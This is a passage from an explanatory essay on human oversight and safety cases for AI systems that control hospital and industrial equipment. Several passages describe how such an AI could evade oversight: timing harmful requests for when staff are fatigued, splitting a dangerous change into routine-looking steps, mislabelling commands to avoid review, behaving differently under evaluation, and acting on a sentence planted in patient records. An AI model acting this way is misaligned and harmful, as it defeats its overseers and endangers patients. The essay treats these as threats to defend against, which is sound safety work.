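A supervisor who sees fewer requests has more time to check each one. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests take an hour and 50 minutes of a shift. The same time divided among ten requests gives 11 minutes each, enough to phone the ward or walk to a gauge. But more time doesn't guarantee attention. Yan also tested an automated reviewer that passed only 10 of the 18 actions to people, including all seven that went too far. Those people blocked slightly fewer of the seven (53.9%) than people who saw everything. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the study can't show how much this filtering would help over a full shift. Anthropic's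 testers did worse as requests accumulated, but even early in a session they caught only about one in six. A hospital would therefore need good design to reach a catch rate of 95%, and would have to measure whether it had.

Even then, staff miss one harmful command every 100 shifts, or about one a month, so their approval can't be the only protection. If an independent hard limit stops 99 of every 100 harmful commands that staff miss, one gets through every 10,000 shifts, or about once every nine years.

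All these figures also rest on the assumption that harmful requests are accidental. A controller acting in bad faith, or an outsider steering it, could wait to make a harmful request until staff have seen 50 routine ones, or split a dangerous change into steps that each look routine.

### The case for leaving people out

Some people instead argue from this evidence that if human approval is so weak, hospitals should rely on it less and let good software act.

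People make the errors that supervision should prevent, as the wrong drug at Vanderbilt and the missing padlock at Buncefield show. The approver in the control room can make errors too, perhaps because they are tired at the end of a night shift.

Some hazards also develop faster than anyone can respond. The unconscious F-16 pilot survived because the guard acted without his approval. Bainbridge, who is often quoted in defence of human operators, argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the possible harm is unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant.

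A nurse who spends nearly two hours of her shift approving commands has that much less time for patients. On a short-staffed ward, losing that time could do more harm than the commands she stops would have done.

A person and an AI together can do worse than the better of the two alone, and this is the hardest point to answer. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that the combinations did worse on average, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement.

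Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. It missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Adding human review to the software would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the person's approval had overruled the software, 800 of the commands it blocked would have run.

The testers and the software also tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If the misses had been independent, about 9.5% of dangerous commands would have passed both reviewers, but 10.4% did. The gap is small here because the testers caught so little. It would matter more with better reviewers who shared blind spots.

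This case shows that a person shouldn't have to approve everything, but it doesn't justify unsupervised control of dangerous equipment. In the example, software that catches 89% of harmful commands would still let one through about every 45 shifts, and Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The pooled experiments also include an exception, in that when people did better than the AI alone, the two together tended to do better still. It is therefore worth involving a person who knows something the AI doesn't, such as that the patient has turned grey or that a technician is under the valve.

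### Sorting the commands

A hospital can divide an AI system's commands by the harm they could do and whether waiting would make it worse.

| Command | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Moves equipment towards a safe state | Automatic, at once; staff learn of it immediately | Closing a reactor's feed valve; reducing a sedative when breathing falters |
| Could do harm that nobody can undo, or changes a limit on the AI | A person approves it first | Cutting the airflow to an isolation room; mixing untested chemicals; widening the AI's permitted range |
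| Stays within limits too tight to injure anyone | The AI | Moving an office setpoint between 19 and 23 °C |

Under this scheme, hazards too fast for people to handle trigger an automatic response, and a nurse on a short-staffed ward sees only a few requests. The tight limits also block some human mistakes, provided the equipment enforces them no matter who sends the command.

An AI needs approval to change a limit even if the change does no immediate harm, because it makes later commands more dangerous. This applies only to limits on the AI's ordinary working range. The AI should not be able to change the limits of a shutdown system or a drug library, even with approval.

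The same command can belong in one row for an office and another for a ward. The safe direction of a change also depends on the drug, since reducing propofol is usually safe but reducing noradrenaline may not be. Some systems, such as a psychiatric ward's doors, have no safe state for an automatic response to switch to, so the hospital needs staff who can get there.

As with doses, the limits have to apply to the total of many small changes. Staff or a fixed program should decide which row a command belongs in, because the AI could otherwise avoid review by labeling a dangerous command as routine.

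### Approvals that people can refuse

For the few commands that need approval, the request should show the command that the equipment will actually receive, the restriction it might break and the physical result. "Reduce the extract fan in isolation room 3, which has an infectious patient; air will leak into the corridor" is harder to approve unread than "Set EF-3 to 20%". Hossain and colleagues take such facts from a separate monitor, never from the agent's own account. Their monitor detected 89.2% of the violations in a test, so a command may be unsafe even when the screen shows no problem.

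Approving a plan may also work better than approving its steps. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but people seem to read plans. A hospital engineer could review the night's ventilation plan at 6 pm and then review only departures from it.

**Two-person release** requires two people to approve a command separately. If each independently catches 70% of harmful commands, both miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second person signs because the first already has, they still miss 30%. The mammogram experiment suggests keeping their judgments independent by hiding the AI's suggestion until each person has committed to an answer. Two nurses could each work out an insulin dose from the patient's chart and enter it, and the pump would start only if both entries matched the AI's.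 This takes staff time, and there may be no second nurse nearby at 3 am, so it suits only the most serious commands that can wait.

**Delayed execution** holds a command for a fixed time, during which anyone affected can cancel it. If the AI proposes at 4 pm to cut a ward's airflow from 10 pm, the day engineer and the nurses have six hours to object. They don't have to act within the process safety time, the interval between the execution of a dangerous command and the harm, because the command has not yet run. But it will run if nobody objects, so the delay protects nobody if the notice appears on a screen that no one reads. Irreversible commands should require approval as well as a delay. The AI must not be able to shorten the delay, and an emergency action towards a safe state should skip it.

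**Independent displays** give staff readings that haven't passed through the AI. Bainbridge endorsed a proposal to wire the main process readings directly to their displays and leave the details to software. The display also has to measure the physical result of a command. A flow meter in the pipe gives evidence that a valve opened, but a light showing that the controller commanded it to open does not. For the isolation room, the pressure gauge beside the door would be enough.

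**Regular manual practice** keeps operators skilled and the manual controls working. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching the process to manual, which suggests that some operators would welcome the practice. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should cover general ways to diagnose a problem as well as rehearsed responses. Owners of good automation need to provide the most practice, because their staff get the least from real faults.

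Staff should also practice refusing harmful requests. A hospital could occasionally insert a harmful request that isn't connected to the equipment, as in the study of Anthropic's testers, and record whether staff stop it. The hospital would need 59 such drills without a miss to show with 95% confidence that staff catch at least 95% of such requests. Managers should tell staff that drills happen and thank people for refusing, even when the request turns out to be genuine and harmless. They shouldn't run drills too often. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it.

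## What must be shown before control is handed over

A hospital that has run 59 drills without a miss has good evidence about its night staff, but safety also depends on whether the pressure gauge works and whether the AI system can change its own limits. A safety case brings these claims together so a reader can see what evidence supports each one and where evidence is missing.

### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

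Engineers build a safety case from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "this door opens within 15 seconds of a push". Evidence is something a sceptic can check, such as the results of 300 tests. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance because the testers pushed no harder than a frail patient could and nobody has altered the lock since. Writers often leave out the argument because it seems obvious to whoever ran the tests.

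Britain's nuclear and chemical industries were already writing safety cases in the 1980s, but the practice spread after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, the night shift on this North Sea oil platform started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its relief valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 men died. Staff had switched the automatic fire pumps to manual to protect divers near the water intakes, and nobody could reach the controls after the explosion.

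Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended in *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990) that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules. Cullen wanted companies to look for their own hazards and show that they had controlled them. His recommendation became law in 1992.

A safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. The safety case that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared with the Ministry of Defence should have caught this hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of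 the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the work as complete. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, had supported the result without properly checking it.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for over 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork to confirm what everyone already believed. An operator whose AI controller has run for a year without trouble could easily make the same mistake. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by people who know the equipment, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the writers would look for dangers.

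Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents, took the criticism further in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. She thought analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that support for safety cases rested mostly on expert opinion, with little measurement of whether they prevent accidents. Both criticisms seem right, and they are reasons to have somebody who gains nothing from the safety case's approval read it and try to refute it.

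### A safety case for one ward's ventilation

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to adjust the ventilation on a ward with isolation rooms. The safety case would include the claim that no command from the AI can push air out of a room that holds an infectious patient. The table breaks this claim into smaller ones and adds three claims that a vendor might offer instead.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Can the hospital support it now? |
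|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff have found the ways a ventilation command could spread infection | A hazard analysis, attacked by an outside team | Largely, but never completely |
| 2. The room controller refuses to go below 12 air changes an hour or to supply more air than it extracts | Inspection of its program; tests at the limits | Yes |
| 3. Fixed wiring stops the supply fan if the extract fan fails | Repeated tests over several years | Yes |
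| 4. The AI cannot alter the limits, the wiring or the gauge by the door | Network plans; an attempted break-in by hired testers | Yes, until somebody changes the network |
| 5. If the AI stops, the room controller keeps the room at 12 air changes an hour | Switching the AI off without warning | Yes |
| 6. The AI chooses safe settings during heatwaves and sensor faults | A long record in those conditions | No |
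| 7. The AI follows only its operator's instructions and reports truthfully | A test that would reveal bad faith | No, if it is an LLM agent |
| 8. The next version will behave like the one the hospital tested | A proven way to compare versions | No |

A safety case that rests on claims 1 to 5 does not need claims 6 to 8, because the room controller enforces the limits and the wiring handles a fan failure whatever the AI commands. If the vendor asks the hospital to remove the limits on the grounds that the AI is capable enough to manage the airflow itself, the case rests on claims 6 to 8 and fails.

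As with the five conditions for supervision, small doubts add up. A hospital that is 95% sure of each of the five claims can be only about 77% sure of the conclusion if the doubts are independent. To be 95% sure overall, it must be about 99% sure of each claim.

Claim 1 is the hardest of the five because nobody can test a list for hazards that are missing from it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Leveson developed, helps with this. For each command, analysts ask what happens if the controller fails to send it, sends it when it is dangerous, sends it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. For the isolation room, asking about order reveals a hazard that a list of wrong settings would miss, because each command is correct by itself. Both fans have to restart after a power cut, and if the supply fan starts first, air flows into the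 corridor until the extract fan catches up.

Under these limits, the AI could do little in an occupied isolation room beyond adjusting the temperature. Most of the energy saving would come from empty rooms, where it could slow the fans. Safety then depends on knowing which rooms are empty. If the AI decides this from the patient records, a late entry or a planted sentence could turn down the airflow around an infectious patient, and claim 2 would no longer protect anyone. A switch by the door that only a nurse can set would take that decision away from the AI, but the hospital would have to show that nurses use it correctly.

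### What the security agencies advise

Government guidance is broadly consistent with the last column of the table. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and eight partner agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and language models can produce plausible but false data.

They also advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. Operators should decide in advance what triggers a return to conventional automation or manual control. On the ward, the trigger might be a room temperature that stays two degrees from the AI's prediction for ten minutes. Testing should start on equipment built for the purpose, then move to realistic systems with real hardware, before the AI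 is used on live equipment.

This advice is sound but leaves the hardest judgements to the operator. The agencies do not say how much active control is too much. Their worked example is a system that predicts when a generator needs maintenance, so it doesn't show what evidence would justify letting an AI move a valve. The guidance is also voluntary.

In May 2026, Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and five partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Even for the office and business systems that the guidance mainly covers, the agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. They also say that, until standards and testing methods mature, operators should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience,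 reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

For an agent that controls equipment, reversibility has to mean that the hospital can undo the effect on people, and not just the setpoint.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend several measures that a ventilation safety case could adopt directly, including preventing agents from writing to logs or changing their own privileges. The agencies also acknowledge the problem with claim 7. Agents may behave differently under evaluation, and gaps in current test methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

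### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, binds companies, but its duties for physical equipment have not started yet. The strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's examples are systems that monitor water pressure and fire alarm controls in data centres. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must assess.

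Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover several of the conditions that supervisors need, but they do not require anyone to approve each command, so a person who only watches may be enough. A stop button also helps little where there is no safe state, as with a locked ward. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, not for drug pumps or reactors.

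In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council postponed these duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

| AI system | Main rules | When the AI-specific duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
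| Safety component in a medical device that needs outside assessment | AI Act | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| Safety component in machinery | Machinery Regulation | New requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

A vendor that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendments do not specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change, which matters for controllers that learn from new data every day.

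The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience. A further provision counts any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component, whatever its maker intended. This is close to judging a system by the worst command it can issue. A vendor might argue that energy-saving software is exempt, but an energy optimiser that can reverse the pressure in an isolation room should count as a safety component under this provision.

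That still may not make the hospital's system high-risk. The list of critical infrastructure includes heating supply but doesn't mention hospital ventilation, and ordinary ventilation equipment doesn't need an outside body's assessment. The system on the ward could therefore endanger patients without falling under the strictest rules. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. Guidelines can interpret the existing categories but can't add new ones.

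### Machinery moves out of the AI Act

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. Lawmakers originally intended machines with a high-risk AI safety component to meet both this regulation and the AI Act. The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including requirements for human oversight, data quality, record-keeping and serious-incident reporting. In principle, a manufacturer no longer needs a separate AI Act assessment, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains.

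Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object that this leaves workers in limbo for two years. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI brake fails to detect a person and leaves no record of why. They blame industry lobbying for the change and fear that the replacement rules will be weaker.

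The dates support only part of this complaint. The AI Act's duties for machinery were originally due to start in August 2027. The postponement to August 2028 also applies to medical devices, which stayed under the Act, so moving machinery out adds no further delay if the Commission meets its deadline. The move does add uncertainty, because nobody has seen the final requirements. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani are right that a standard cannot create a duty missing from the law.

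They also claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. This is true of data quality and bias, but it goes too far if it suggests that AI in machines is unregulated. The regulation already requires an outside body to assess safety components that learn and change their own behaviour. A machine may not change its safety settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning, and it must keep records of safety-related software decisions for a year. The ban on changing safety settings matches the premise that a safeguard must be beyond the controller's influence. But the forklift's brake might avoid the compulsory outside assessment if it was trained once at the factory and does not learn afterwards. The rule concerns systems with "self-evolving" behaviour, and it is debatable whether that term covers such systems.

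### What functional-safety standards say about AI

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly when needed, such as a shutdown valve closing. The main international standard is IEC 61508. The process-industry standard, which grades shutdown systems by safety integrity level, is based on it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely mentions AI, but a table of software techniques marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" for every safety integrity level above the lowest. An engineer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice.

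The technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) sorts AI by how well existing methods can establish its safety. Class I technology can meet existing functional-safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III nobody knows a set of methods that would be enough. An LLM agent that chooses airflow would currently be hard to place anywhere but Class III.

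The report also sorts AI by its role, which affects how much that class matters. On the ward, an AI that decides when to stop the supply fan would be part of the safety function. An AI that helps engineers program the interlock is a development tool. An AI that runs the ventilation alongside a separate interlock is outside the safety function but may still affect it indirectly, unless engineers have isolated the two well enough to prevent this.

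An AI can make a safety interlock fail more often without touching it, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose the interlock fails one time in every 100 that it is needed. Under the old controls it was needed about once a year, so it would fail about once in 100 years. If an AI saves energy by running the fans so close to their limits that the interlock is needed every week, the interlock would fail about once in two years. A safety case should therefore record how often the AI triggers each protection, as well as whether the protection works.

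TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so no company can certify a product against it. Its planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, but was still in draft in 2025. Even after publication, a technical specification ranks below a full international standard and binds nobody unless a law, regulator or contract adopts it. CISA and its partners also listed the lack of AI standards for operational technology as an obstacle for operators.

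### The cost of waiting for proof

One can object that requiring this much proof could keep out a system that is safer than current hospital practice. If an AI would prevent infections, some patients will get those infections during each year spent gathering evidence, and nobody will write incident reports about these cases.

Suppose an isolation room loses its pressure unnoticed on four nights a year, and an AI that could adjust the fans would reduce this to one. Waiting three years for proof before giving the AI control would then mean nine more nights of lost pressure. But the AI could meanwhile detect the loss of pressure and alert a nurse. If she responds in time on 80% of the nights when the AI would have fixed the problem, waiting would lead to fewer than two additional nights of lost pressure.

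The numbers are invented, and on a ward where nobody answers alerts the figure would stay close to nine. The objection is strongest where staff are scarce and the AI's advantage depends on acting quickly. To know whether it applies, a hospital has to measure how often its rooms lose pressure now, using a cheap recording gauge. Without that measurement, neither side can show that the AI is safer than present practice.

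### Authority in stages

Control can be handed over in stages as proof builds up. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend phased deployment, in which an agent gets more access and independence as evidence accumulates and loses them after failures. Google's cooling system moved from advice to direct control in this way. For the ward, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | What the AI may do | What the hospital must show before the next stage |
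|---|---|---|
| Advice | Propose settings, which an engineer enters by hand | A full year of proposals, including a summer and staged sensor faults, with every dangerous proposal explained |
| Approval | Send a command after an engineer confirms it | Staff refuse planted harmful requests; the room controller rejects every forbidden test command; the ward runs safely when the AI stops |
| Narrow autonomy | Change the temperature between 20 and 24 °C, and slow the fans in rooms that a nurse has marked empty | Any wider authority starts again at the advice stage |

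The advice stage can reveal hazards that nobody listed, such as a proposal to restart the fans in the wrong order. It also shows whether the savings justify the effort. But 300 harmless proposals in a row show only that fewer than about one in 100 is dangerous, and the engineer filters out the AI's worst ideas before they reach the fans. The approval stage can also mislead, because a high approval rate may only mean that staff have stopped reading the proposals.

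Good behaviour in the early stages also can't establish that an AI can be trusted. An AI that behaves differently under evaluation could pass both stages, and so could one that nobody has yet tried to attack. The case for the last stage therefore has to rest on limits that make even the worst available command harmless, with the AI's record as additional support. Five years of perfect performance would justify considering wider limits, but the hospital would still need a new argument for why nobody would be hurt if the AI misbehaved within them.

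The AI should also lose authority more easily than it gains it. A new model version, a new software tool, a replaced sensor or a change in the ward's patients can invalidate evidence the hospital relied on. The manager who would have to withdraw the AI's authority may also have a budget that depends on the savings. The hospital should therefore write down the triggers for withdrawal before the AI starts work. The room controller should enforce those it can detect by automatically returning the ward to fixed settings and keeping it there until somebody has repaired the safety case.
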